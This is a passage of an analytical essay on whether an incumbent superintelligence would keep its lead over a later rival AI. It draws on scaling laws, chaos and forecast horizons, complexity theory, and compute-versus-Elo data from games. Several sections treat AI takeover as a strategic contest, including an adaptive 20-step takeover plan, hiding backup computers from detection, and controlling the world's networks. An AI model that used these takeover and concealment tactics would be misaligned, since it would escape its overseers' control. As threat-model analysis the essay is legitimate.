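The argument that intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute, which earlier gave the incumbent a permanent lead, comes from discussions on internet forums. It compares AI benchmarks with human IQ tests:

1. An AI's chance of passing a test follows an S-curve when one plots it against the logarithm of effective training compute. The chance typically rises from 10 to 90 per cent as compute grows about tenfold.
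2. People's chance of answering an IQ question follows a similar curve when one plots it against IQ. It typically rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points.
3. If the two curves describe the same thing, ten times the compute is worth about 50 IQ points. The argument's defender thinks the true figure could be anywhere between 25 and 100.

On that estimate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 900/50 = 18 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The defender concludes that an IQ of around 2,000 is physically impossible to reach in the solar system. This intelligence ceiling would come only from a shortage of resources. An incumbent with a hundred times the latecomer's compute would be 100 points ahead.

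The first step has the same mathematical form as the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted. If the chance of success rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a tenfold increase, it is

1 / (1 + (*C*<sub>task</sub>/*C*)<sup>1.9</sup>)

where *C*<sub>task</sub> is the compute at which an AI succeeds half the time. This is their formula with a starting score of 0, a maximum of 1 and *B* = 1.9. Both sides approach a perfect score on any given task, as the hopeful argument requires. But if there are tasks of every difficulty, there is always one with *C*<sub>task</sub> midway between the two AIs on the logarithmic scale. An incumbent with ten times the compute would succeed at it 90 per cent of the time and the latecomer 10 per cent. The lead moves from task to task and never closes, provided that harder tasks keep turning up and still matter to the contest.

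Critics reply that the curves look alike because of how people design tests. Test makers mix easy and hard questions so that a benchmark stays useful for a year or so, and the width of the curve depends on that mixture. A benchmark with a wider range of difficulty would have given a different number of IQ points for the same increase in compute. This objection undermines the figure of 50 points more than it undermines the logarithmic relationship, since success on a single question might still follow an S-curve.

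A more fundamental objection is that nobody has a scale on which to check whether intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that measuring how fast AI is improving requires units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Existing measures may rank AIs correctly, but a small step in a score could be a large step in ability, or the reverse. If so, the logarithmic claim depends partly on the choice of units, and an IQ scale that runs to 2,000 doesn't show who would win a contest.

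The human evidence is also thin. IQ tests give good data only between about 70 and 145, far below 1,000. If 50 points equalled a factor of ten in effective compute, people within three standard deviations of the average would differ by up to nearly two orders of magnitude, although their brains differ far less in size and energy use. The defender suggests that some brains have more efficient designs, learned from better material, or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought. But then the human comparison is weak evidence about two AIs that share a design and differ only in the size of the machine.

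Direct tests have so far given a lower figure. On IQ questions kept offline so that models couldn't train on the answers, the best scores rose by about 15 to 20 points a year while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. The defender replies that AI abilities are uneven, which makes a total score rise more slowly than ability on any one kind of question. On either figure, having ten times the effective compute is an advantage, but the resulting gap in ability may be closer to the gap between two capable colleagues than to an overwhelming one.

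### How far the extrapolation reaches

The text experiments cover about eleven orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments spanned eight, up to roughly 10²¹ operations, and training Chinchilla took nearly 6 × 10²³. The physical limits estimated earlier allow about 23 more orders of magnitude of effective compute on Earth, about twice the range these laws describe.

Extending the laws has worked over much shorter distances. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used training runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ operations to choose the best model size for a budget nearly 200 times larger, and the model they built beat its larger rivals. But they also noticed a slight bend in the data, so the smallest and largest models led to different predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula predicted loss less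 accurately as the jump in compute grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes.

Predictions for reinforcement learning have been tested over an even shorter range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found them highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and more variable for coding and planning. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months, so predictions up to twice the compute don't reach far into the future even at the present pace.

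Developers would also run out of text to train on. About 11 of the 23 orders of magnitude would come from more and better chips, and the rest from software. If training compute grew by 11 orders of magnitude and developers still divided it equally between model size and data, they would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which is about 300,000 times Chinchilla's training text and far more than the internet holds. An AI of that size would have to learn mostly from experiments, simulations and its own earlier work, and a scaling law fitted to human writing is a poor guide to how much it would learn from them.

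Extrapolation is therefore least reliable at the scales that matter most for the contest. If ability began to level off at 10³⁵ operations, every experiment so far would have given the same results as if it never levelled off, and two AIs that had completed all research might both be well beyond that point.

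## Tasks where more thinking stops helping

Even if neither AI can reach an intelligence ceiling, many tasks have their own ceilings. A task ceiling is the best result that any mind could get on a task, however long it thought. If the tasks that decide a contest have low ceilings, the latecomer can match the incumbent at those tasks while remaining less intelligent overall.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why a superintelligence might do little better than a person at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no mind can do it well. The hard tasks, which matter more in a contest between superintelligences, include predicting chaotic systems, forecasting human affairs and solving problems that need too much computation. A goal may also depend on only a limited number of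 facts, in which case a mind that knows them all has little left to work out.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is *e*<sub>0</sub> and the error doubles every *T* days. After *t* days it is

*e*(*t*) = *e*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, such as the typical difference between two random days in the same season. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecast horizon:

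*t* = *T* log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*<sub>0</sub>)

Halving the initial error therefore adds *T* days to the horizon, however small the error already was. Measuring ten times more precisely adds about 3.3*T* days, because log<sub>2</sub>(10) ≈ 3.3.

If errors double once a day, a latecomer whose initial error is a thousandth of *E* can forecast about ten days ahead. The table shows how much further ahead an incumbent with better measurements could forecast.

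| Incumbent's initial error compared with the latecomer's | Incumbent's forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| The same | 10 days |
| A tenth | 13 days |
| A thousandth | 20 days |
| A millionth | 30 days |

Adding sensors also improves precision slowly. When their errors are random and independent, the error of their average falls only with the square root of their number, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many sensors. An incumbent with ten times the latecomer's sensors could forecast only 1.7 days further ahead. Extra compute can reduce errors in the calculation, but not errors in the measurements. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that forecasters have used exponentially more compute on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

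A logarithm has no maximum, so the formula gives diminishing returns but no ceiling. The ceiling comes from physics, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale that no instrument can remove. In a system whose errors doubled every second, an uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, would grow to a metre in about 33 seconds.

Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. Anyone with good records can say how often it rains in London in March, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson add that even the statistics can be unpredictable if they change chaotically themselves or depend on how the system started.

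They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, neither AI could be sure how a person would respond to everything it might say, and both would find it hard to control people precisely over long periods.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

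Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting particular weather at about two weeks. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing the initial error tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. If the two figures are comparable, ten times the precision adds five days, which corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half.

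In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to challenge the two-week limit. They started a forecast from the best available record of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the neural network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error, and repeated this over longer and longer periods.

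They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a smaller set that they adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts were useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. The changes also partly compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

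Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted GraphCast itself and left the starting state alone. This improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so one cannot tell from a better forecast alone whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. They partly separated the two errors by accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements then shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent.

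The traditional limit assumes that errors begin in small features of the atmosphere and spread quickly to large ones. The version of GraphCast in these experiments divides the world into cells about 110 kilometres across at the equator, which are too coarse to include those small features, and this may make its forecasts look better than they are. Vonich and Hakim suspect instead that small features affect the large patterns only weakly, and that the large patterns are predictable for a month. That would roughly double the limit, but GraphCast's simulated weather is still chaotic, with errors that double in about a day.

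A better weather model would add little to the incumbent's lead, because the latecomer could copy it. AI weather models also run much faster than traditional simulations, so the latecomer would probably have enough compute to use one.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said in a lecture on weather that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's later paraphrase of the remark.

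Control can work because a chaotic system amplifies small pushes as well as small errors. If differences double every day, a push made ten days in advance needs only about a thousandth of the strength of one made at the last moment. Choosing the right push is hard because nobody can calculate its effect beyond the forecast horizon. A controller therefore does better to look a short way ahead, make a small correction and look again. A person can keep a broom balanced on one hand by watching it and moving, without being able to predict which way it would fall a minute from now.

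Even when more thinking stops improving its predictions, an incumbent may still be able to get what it wants by controlling the outcome. For example, if it could not forecast the price of steel, it might buy enough steel mills to set the price. This kind of control takes sensors, machines and quick reactions, and the incumbent would have more of all three.

The latecomer can also push the system, and its small pushes grow just as fast. Its job might be easier if it only wants to spoil its rival's plan, because almost any push would do that, while the rival has to find the one push in many that leads where it wants.

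### Forecasting human affairs

Elections, wars and markets depend on many people whose decisions nobody can observe in full. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that forecasts of such events have a high "irreducible error" and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The economist Noah Smith quotes the prediction in a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion.

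The Brier score makes the idea of irreducible error precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability *p*, given everything a forecaster could know, and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

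The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error added by the forecaster's mistake. For an event with a probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 0.8 expects 0.22. A mistake of ten percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports October 2025 scores of 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. If the superforecasters had been at the ceiling, the difference of 0.02 would mean that GPT-4.5's probabilities were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

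AI forecasters have probably caught up since then. The forecasting website Metaculus headed two of its 2025 reports "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and "Pros Maintain Clear Lead". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in May 2026 AI was approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of Metaculus users but was still far behind the site's professionals. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near-tie between AI and superforecasters on a separate test.

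*AI forecasting in 2026* follows Metaculus's own bots through three tournaments between summer 2025 and spring 2026, where they came 37th, 23rd and 33rd. Each time they beat more than 90 per cent of entrants but ranked in the lower half of those who had answered most of the questions.

The near-tie on ForecastBench could mean that AI and the superforecasters have both reached the ceiling, or that AI was overtaking the superforecasters when the comparison took place. It would take more than one comparison to tell which, because the two would stay level for years if both were at the ceiling, whereas AI would soon pull ahead if it was overtaking them.

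*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, notes that a lead like that of Cassi, one of the top AI forecasters, could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.41). It also finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. The price may already reflect nearly everything that can be learned from public information, or the test may have too few questions to detect a small advantage.

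An absolute scale can't resolve the question either. Astral Codex Ten points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since the best AI forecasters have not clearly outperformed the superforecasters. But a tie would show that AI forecasters had reached a ceiling only if the superforecasters had reached it too.

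The ceiling also depends on who has which information. If an election looks like an even bet from public sources, the best expected Brier score is 0.25. An AI that ran the telephone network might learn enough to put one candidate's chance of winning at 90 per cent, which would lower its best expected score to 0.09. The contestants on Metaculus mostly work from the same public information, whereas an incumbent that controlled most of the world's networks would not share what it learned. A latecomer couldn't make up for the missing information by thinking longer.

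### Problems that grow too fast

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam uses it to argue that AI will not suddenly become godlike, because the work needed to solve most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Computational chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they did in the 1950s and still find their problems hard.

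Naam suggests that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grew with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because the square root of two is about 70 per cent of two. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argues that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on them need never run out of work. Gwern quotes both arguments and replies that an AI could always match itself by making a copy, and that computers play chess and Go far better than people even though both games are hard in the way Myhrvold describes.

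In Gwern's reconstruction, the argument is that most tasks that matter are in very hard classes, that anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes, and that the best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Gwern also disputes the next step, that slightly larger solutions bring only slightly larger rewards.

Gwern objects to the first two premises by pointing out that the theory usually describes the worst case and an exact answer. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the work can grow exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case. Yet people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so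 that a robot that is bad at finding its way can follow them.

The reply to the third premise is that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two programs whose work grows at the same rate can differ in speed by a factor of thousands because one has better code or more suitable chips. An agent with more resources can also use more of them.

These replies are strong when comparing people with AI. They help an incumbent much less against a latecomer that has finished the same research, because the latecomer has the same shortcuts, code and kind of chips. The only constant factor left is the compute ratio. The next table shows what the incumbent gains from having ten times the compute if the largest problem the latecomer can manage is size 100.

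| How the work grows with size *n* | Largest problem the incumbent can solve |
|---|---|
| As *n* | 1,000 |
| As *n*<sup>2</sup> | 316 |
| As *n*<sup>3</sup> | 215 |
| As 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 103 |

Approximate solutions reduce the incumbent's advantage further. If the latecomer can plan a delivery route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length, the incumbent's route can be at most 0.05 per cent shorter, however intelligent the incumbent is.

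Some problems don't allow approximation. For example, a key that is almost right will not open an encrypted message. If the only way to break a code is to try every key, each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A latecomer that adds four bits therefore makes the attack 16 times harder, which more than cancels a tenfold lead in compute. An intelligent attacker would look for another way in. Gwern lists some that the US National Security Agency has used, including intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting bugs before anyone else knows about them. Any of these often matters more than how hard the code is to break in theory.

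### Limits that turned out to be false

Few of the limits in complexity theory have proofs. When nobody has found a fast method for solving a problem, researchers often assume that the problem is hard. In October 2026, two of the best-known assumptions of this kind turned out to be false.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and decades of research had made it only slightly faster. Finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network of *n* points took about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and argued from this that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the first exponent to 1.9992 and the second to 2.9995. Anthropic's AI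 model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it.

Earlier work had shown that a fast way to find triangles in certain sparse networks would speed up both problems. Finding the triangles amounts to multiplying two tables of numbers when only a few entries of the result are needed. The new algorithm uses a 1982 multiplication method but skips the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other multiplication methods and failed.

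The practical gain is tiny. For 3SUM, the number of steps falls by a factor of *n*<sup>0.0008</sup>, a reduction of less than 2 per cent for a list of a billion numbers. This estimate ignores constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers.

Researchers are already improving on the result. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different method that takes about five pages to explain. It also refutes the corresponding assumption for sums of five numbers, seven numbers and every larger odd count.

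A more famous conjectured limit, the exponential time hypothesis, was disproved later the same month. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so as to satisfy a set of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the work must grow exponentially with *n* in the worst case. Cook (2026) announced on his blog, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, that the hypothesis had been disproved. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method whose work grows more slowly than any exponential. One of Anthropic's research models found the core of the method without human input.

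OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility in turn on any problem with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a problem with that many variables.

These discoveries raise the technology ceiling in theory but don't yet change what either AI could do in practice. They also weaken any claim that a task has a low ceiling just because generations of experts failed to improve on it.

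### Relevant facts and rival minds

Another suggestion, from an online discussion, is that ability peaks because only a limited part of reality is relevant to any goal. An AI that wants to take over the world needs to know how the internet works, but not the diameter of every stone in the Rhine. Once it understands everything relevant, more compute doesn't help. If people collectively understand nearly that much already, superintelligence might be less dangerous than it seems, though the person who suggested this doesn't think it very likely.

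One reply accepted that a peak probably exists but put it far above the human level. It added that speed would still be an advantage in a conflict between equally knowledgeable minds, though only up to some peak speed. Another reply pointed out that the number of relevant facts can grow. Any new protective software may contain flaws, so an attempt to block one attack can make others possible.

The second reply is especially important when the opponent is a superintelligence, because the relevant facts then include what the opponent knows, believes and intends. Each side can change those facts by thinking. If the incumbent predicts what the latecomer will do, and the latecomer realizes this, the latecomer may do something else. Neither side can finish predicting the other if its prediction has to include the other's prediction of it.

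A large difference in compute could break this circle. An incumbent with ten times the latecomer's compute could run an exact copy of the latecomer on a tenth of its own chips and see what the copy decided. The latecomer could not do the same. But the copy would predict the original only if it started in the same state and received the same information, and the latecomer would guard both.

The latecomer could also make some choices at random, using a physical process that no program can predict. If it hides a backup in one of a hundred equally suitable places, a single guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right, however intelligent the guesser is. The incumbent could improve its chances by searching many places at once, but that depends more on having many machines than on intelligence. However, randomness protects only the choice itself. If the latecomer had guarded against ten ways of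 detecting a hidden computer, the incumbent could still win by thinking of an eleventh.

### Diminishing returns in the economy

In his essay, Smith looks to the economy for signs of a ceiling. He thinks AI is already smarter than people, and mentions that it had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem. Yet employment has changed little, productivity has grown at a decent but unremarkable rate, and most people live much as before.

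One explanation is that laws, institutions and other bottlenecks slow everything down. A more radical one is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. A ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Chollet thinks clever people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory.

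The economic evidence is weak on this point. A society that had only just acquired superintelligence would look much the same whether the returns were small or whether it had not yet had time to use it. Noahpinion treats diminishing returns as a possibility and describes three ways in which AI could bring large gains even so:

- People can build more of it. The number of human minds depends on births, but the number of AI minds depends on how many chips and robots the economy produces.
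- It can gather knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread over the whole workforce. An AI that watched a factory through enough sensors could collect such tricks and test new ones.
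- It might use regularities that are too complicated for a person to understand or explain. Smith calls them "cloud laws" and gives human language as an example, since AI has mastered it without anyone finding simple rules behind it.

In a contest, all three would favour the incumbent. It has more chips, and if it runs most of the world's factories, it can watch them. The latecomer would also find it harder to learn everything the incumbent knows, because, as in the Zeiss example, there may be no blueprint to steal. Some cloud laws might be so complicated that only a model too large for the latecomer's hardware could use them.

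### Which parts of a contest have low ceilings

Ceilings are low where success depends on information that neither side can get, or where an ordinary plan is already close to the best. Predicting long-range weather, the outcome of a close election or a random hiding place is limited by missing information, while ordinary plans for routing supply trucks are already close to the best. In practice, the ceiling is also low for breaking good encryption by trying every key, because the defender can make the problem harder with far less effort than the attacker needs to add compute.

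The ceiling on useful thinking is much higher in tasks where a mind can keep looking for better answers and recognise them when it finds them. Searching a rival's new software for flaws is the clearest case, and inventing a kind of attack that the rival has not prepared for is probably another. The opponent keeps changing the problem, so neither side runs out of difficult questions. Reacting faster to events also keeps helping until the reactions are as fast as the machines that carry them out.

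A long plan usually combines both kinds of task. Suppose a takeover requires all 20 steps of a plan to succeed, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing for reasons nobody could foresee. A fixed plan would succeed only 36 per cent of the time, however intelligent the planner. But the incumbent can change its plan as it goes. With more compute, it can prepare for more of the ways a step might fail, and when one does, it can find another route before the latecomer works out how to take advantage.

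## Measured returns to extra compute in games

Board games are the closest thing to a measured contest between technological equals. Both players know all the rules, neither can invent new pieces, and researchers can run the same program on both sides while giving one side more compute. The results test two premises of the reply: that more compute still makes a mind better when the designs are equal, and that a better mind still wins.

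Games also leave out many features of real conflicts. In Hex, chess, checkers and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so the faster thinker never gets an extra move. The two sides normally start with equal forces, and neither can seize the other's computers, find an ally or build more pieces. Extra compute could therefore help more or less in a real conflict than it does in these games.

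### Hex on small boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because a bigger board makes the game harder without changing its rules. Jones used DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, a search program looks at possible continuations, concentrating on those the network rates highly, and the network then learns to imitate the result of the search.

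Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against each other in about 700 million games. An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on these boards. Jones gave perfect play an Elo rating of zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

As training compute increased, the best rating on every board stayed at the level of random play, then rose by 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and then levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's compute is 150 Elo ahead and wins about 70 per cent of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. A player with ten times the compute wins about 95 per cent.

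A much simpler game gives nearly the same odds. Suppose each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. With ten times the compute, its chance is 10/11, or 91 per cent. These chances stay the same if both sides increase their compute by the same factor. The gap between their highest numbers may shrink as both draw more, as in the earlier bell-curve example, but the higher number wins however small the margin. Jones thinks the match with Hex may be a coincidence.

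The final flat part is a task ceiling that both sides can reach. On the 9 × 9 board, a network needed less than three hours on one graphics card to play almost perfectly, and more compute didn't help after that. But each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that trend continued, perfect play on a 19 × 19 board would take 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much compute as on 9 × 9. An incumbent with ten times the latecomer's compute could play perfectly on a board only about one size larger than the latecomer could.

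Jones also varied how much the programs searched during play. Ten times as much training compute made up for a roughly fifteenfold cut in compute during play. A latecomer with a tenth of the incumbent's chips could therefore compensate by giving its network about seven times as much training compute as the incumbent's. That training would take about seventy times as long as the incumbent's, and it would work only if the incumbent stopped training in the meantime.

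The exchange rate between training compute and running compute can also be used to find the cheaper way to improve a model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a developer who has spent £1 million on training a model and £1 on running it. Spending £15 on running it would bring the same improvement as spending £10 million on training.

### Other games

The gain from extra compute varies a lot between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, a player's strength grew in proportion to *C*<sup>0.55</sup>, where *C* is training compute and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that the first beats the second. Ten times the compute multiplied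 the odds of winning by about 3.5, compared with nearly 18 in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the two figures differ so much. The cause might be the games themselves or the design of the networks, since Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

Their players also stopped improving when they approached perfect play. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo of a solver that plays perfectly.

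A larger network can play worse than a smaller one. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of different sizes on checkers and on Oware, an African game in which players move seeds around a board. Strength rose with size at first and then fell. The networks had not reached perfect play, because Oware networks with different training settings did better. Strength probably fell because many games end in the same few positions, which therefore appear very often in training. The largest networks became better at those endings and worse at the more important early positions. Two AIs that had finished all research would presumably know how to avoid this problem, but extra hardware alone doesn't solve it.

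The longest record comes from computer chess and Go. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' compute grew by a factor of 10⁸. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo in chess and 246 in Go. Thompson and colleagues attribute the need for exponentially more compute to the number of positions a program must check, which multiplies with each move it looks ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. The programs' software also improved over this period, so better algorithms may account for some of the gain.

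Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, kept the trained network fixed and changed only how much it searched. The network, which cost $43.20 to train, had a rating of 1,658 when it chose moves without searching and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times per move.

| Game and kind of compute | Elo gained from ten times the compute | Expected score of the side with more |
|---|---|---|
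| Hex, training | 500 | 0.95 |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training | 220 | 0.78 |
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 0.80 |
| Braun's network, from 100 to 1,000 searches | 469 | 0.94 |
| Braun's network, from 1,000 to 10,000 searches | 189 | 0.75 |
| Braun's network, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 137 | 0.69 |

In the last three rows, the same tenfold lead gives the incumbent a smaller advantage as both sides search more, which suggests that more search on both sides helps a latecomer.

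Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth of the parameters to imitate the larger one. The small network reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the larger one reached 2,925 with 1,000. If the work per search is proportional to the network's size, the small network played slightly worse despite doing seven or eight times as much computing. A latecomer whose hardware could run only a small mind might not be able to compensate by thinking for longer.

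### Felten's argument from chess

Chess ratings have also served as evidence that machine intelligence will grow slowly. In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten pointed out on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially.

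Felten was replying to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential increases in a machine's intelligence brought only linear improvements in its designs. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and after time *T* it would be roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Ten times as much time would bring only a little more than ten times as much intelligence, which would not be an explosion. Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess in this way, but he finds it very plausible.

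The argument depends on treating Elo as the natural measure of skill. The same programs improved exponentially on the strength scale that Ord describes. It's unclear which scale is right for measuring a machine's ability to design other machines, and we can't determine that from chess ratings.

While the compute ratio stays fixed, the latecomer catches up only if each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer Elo points than the last, so slow growth alone wouldn't help it.

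### Doubling a chess program's time

That number does fall in chess. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller had the chess program Komodo 9.3 play matches of 3,000 games against itself, with one side getting twice as much time as the other. The table shows four of the eight matches, as reported in Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics*. The times are for a whole game, and each player also got a small amount of extra time per move.

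| Time of slower and faster-thinking side | Elo gained by doubling | Wins for the side with more time | Draws | Losses | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 seconds | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% | 7.7 |
| 80 and 160 seconds | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% | 7.6 |
| 320 and 640 seconds | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% | 5.8 |
| 1,280 and 2,560 seconds | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% | 4.3 |

The side with less time hardly ever won. Having longer to think turned many of its losses into draws but barely changed how often it won.

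Frequent draws make Elo a misleading guide to the advantage of extra compute. A contributor to the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* notes that the gain from doubling time falls much less if draws are excluded. In Strangmüller's matches, the Elo gain from doubling fell by nearly two-thirds, but the side with more time still won more than four games for each one it lost. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the programmer H. G. Muller imagines a more extreme case in which 90 per cent of games are draws, the stronger side wins 9.9 per cent and the weaker side wins 0.1 per cent. The stronger side wins 99 per cent of decisive games but is only 34 Elo ahead.

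The value of such a lead depends on how many games the two sides play. In a single game, the weaker side avoids defeat 90 per cent of the time. If they kept playing until somebody won, the weaker side would have a 1 per cent chance of being the winner. The chance that the first 22 games would all be draws is less than 10 per cent.

The strongest programs gain even less from extra time. In 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* gave eleven programs between one and sixteen seconds per move. Stockfish 14, the strongest of them, gained only 15 to 38 Elo each time it had twice as long as its opponent, and 83 to 89 per cent of the games were draws. Fruit 2.1, which was about 1,000 Elo weaker, gained 112 to 124 Elo from each doubling and drew fewer than half its games. But Stockfish with sixteen seconds per move still scored 66.8 per cent against itself with one second, and the tester concluded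 that there was plenty of room for improvement.

Extra processors help a chess engine a little less than extra time does. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that a copy with eight times the normal thinking time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5 against a copy with the normal time, a lead of 218 Elo. A copy with eight processor threads and the normal time led by 179 Elo. Chess search therefore runs in parallel fairly well, and an incumbent could use most of its extra chips even in a single game.

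The same page reports that Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to play as well as Stockfish 17 in very fast games, and about sixteen times as much in slower ones. A latecomer with better software could therefore beat an incumbent with ten times its compute, but only before the two sides reach the technology ceiling.

### How draws protect the weaker side

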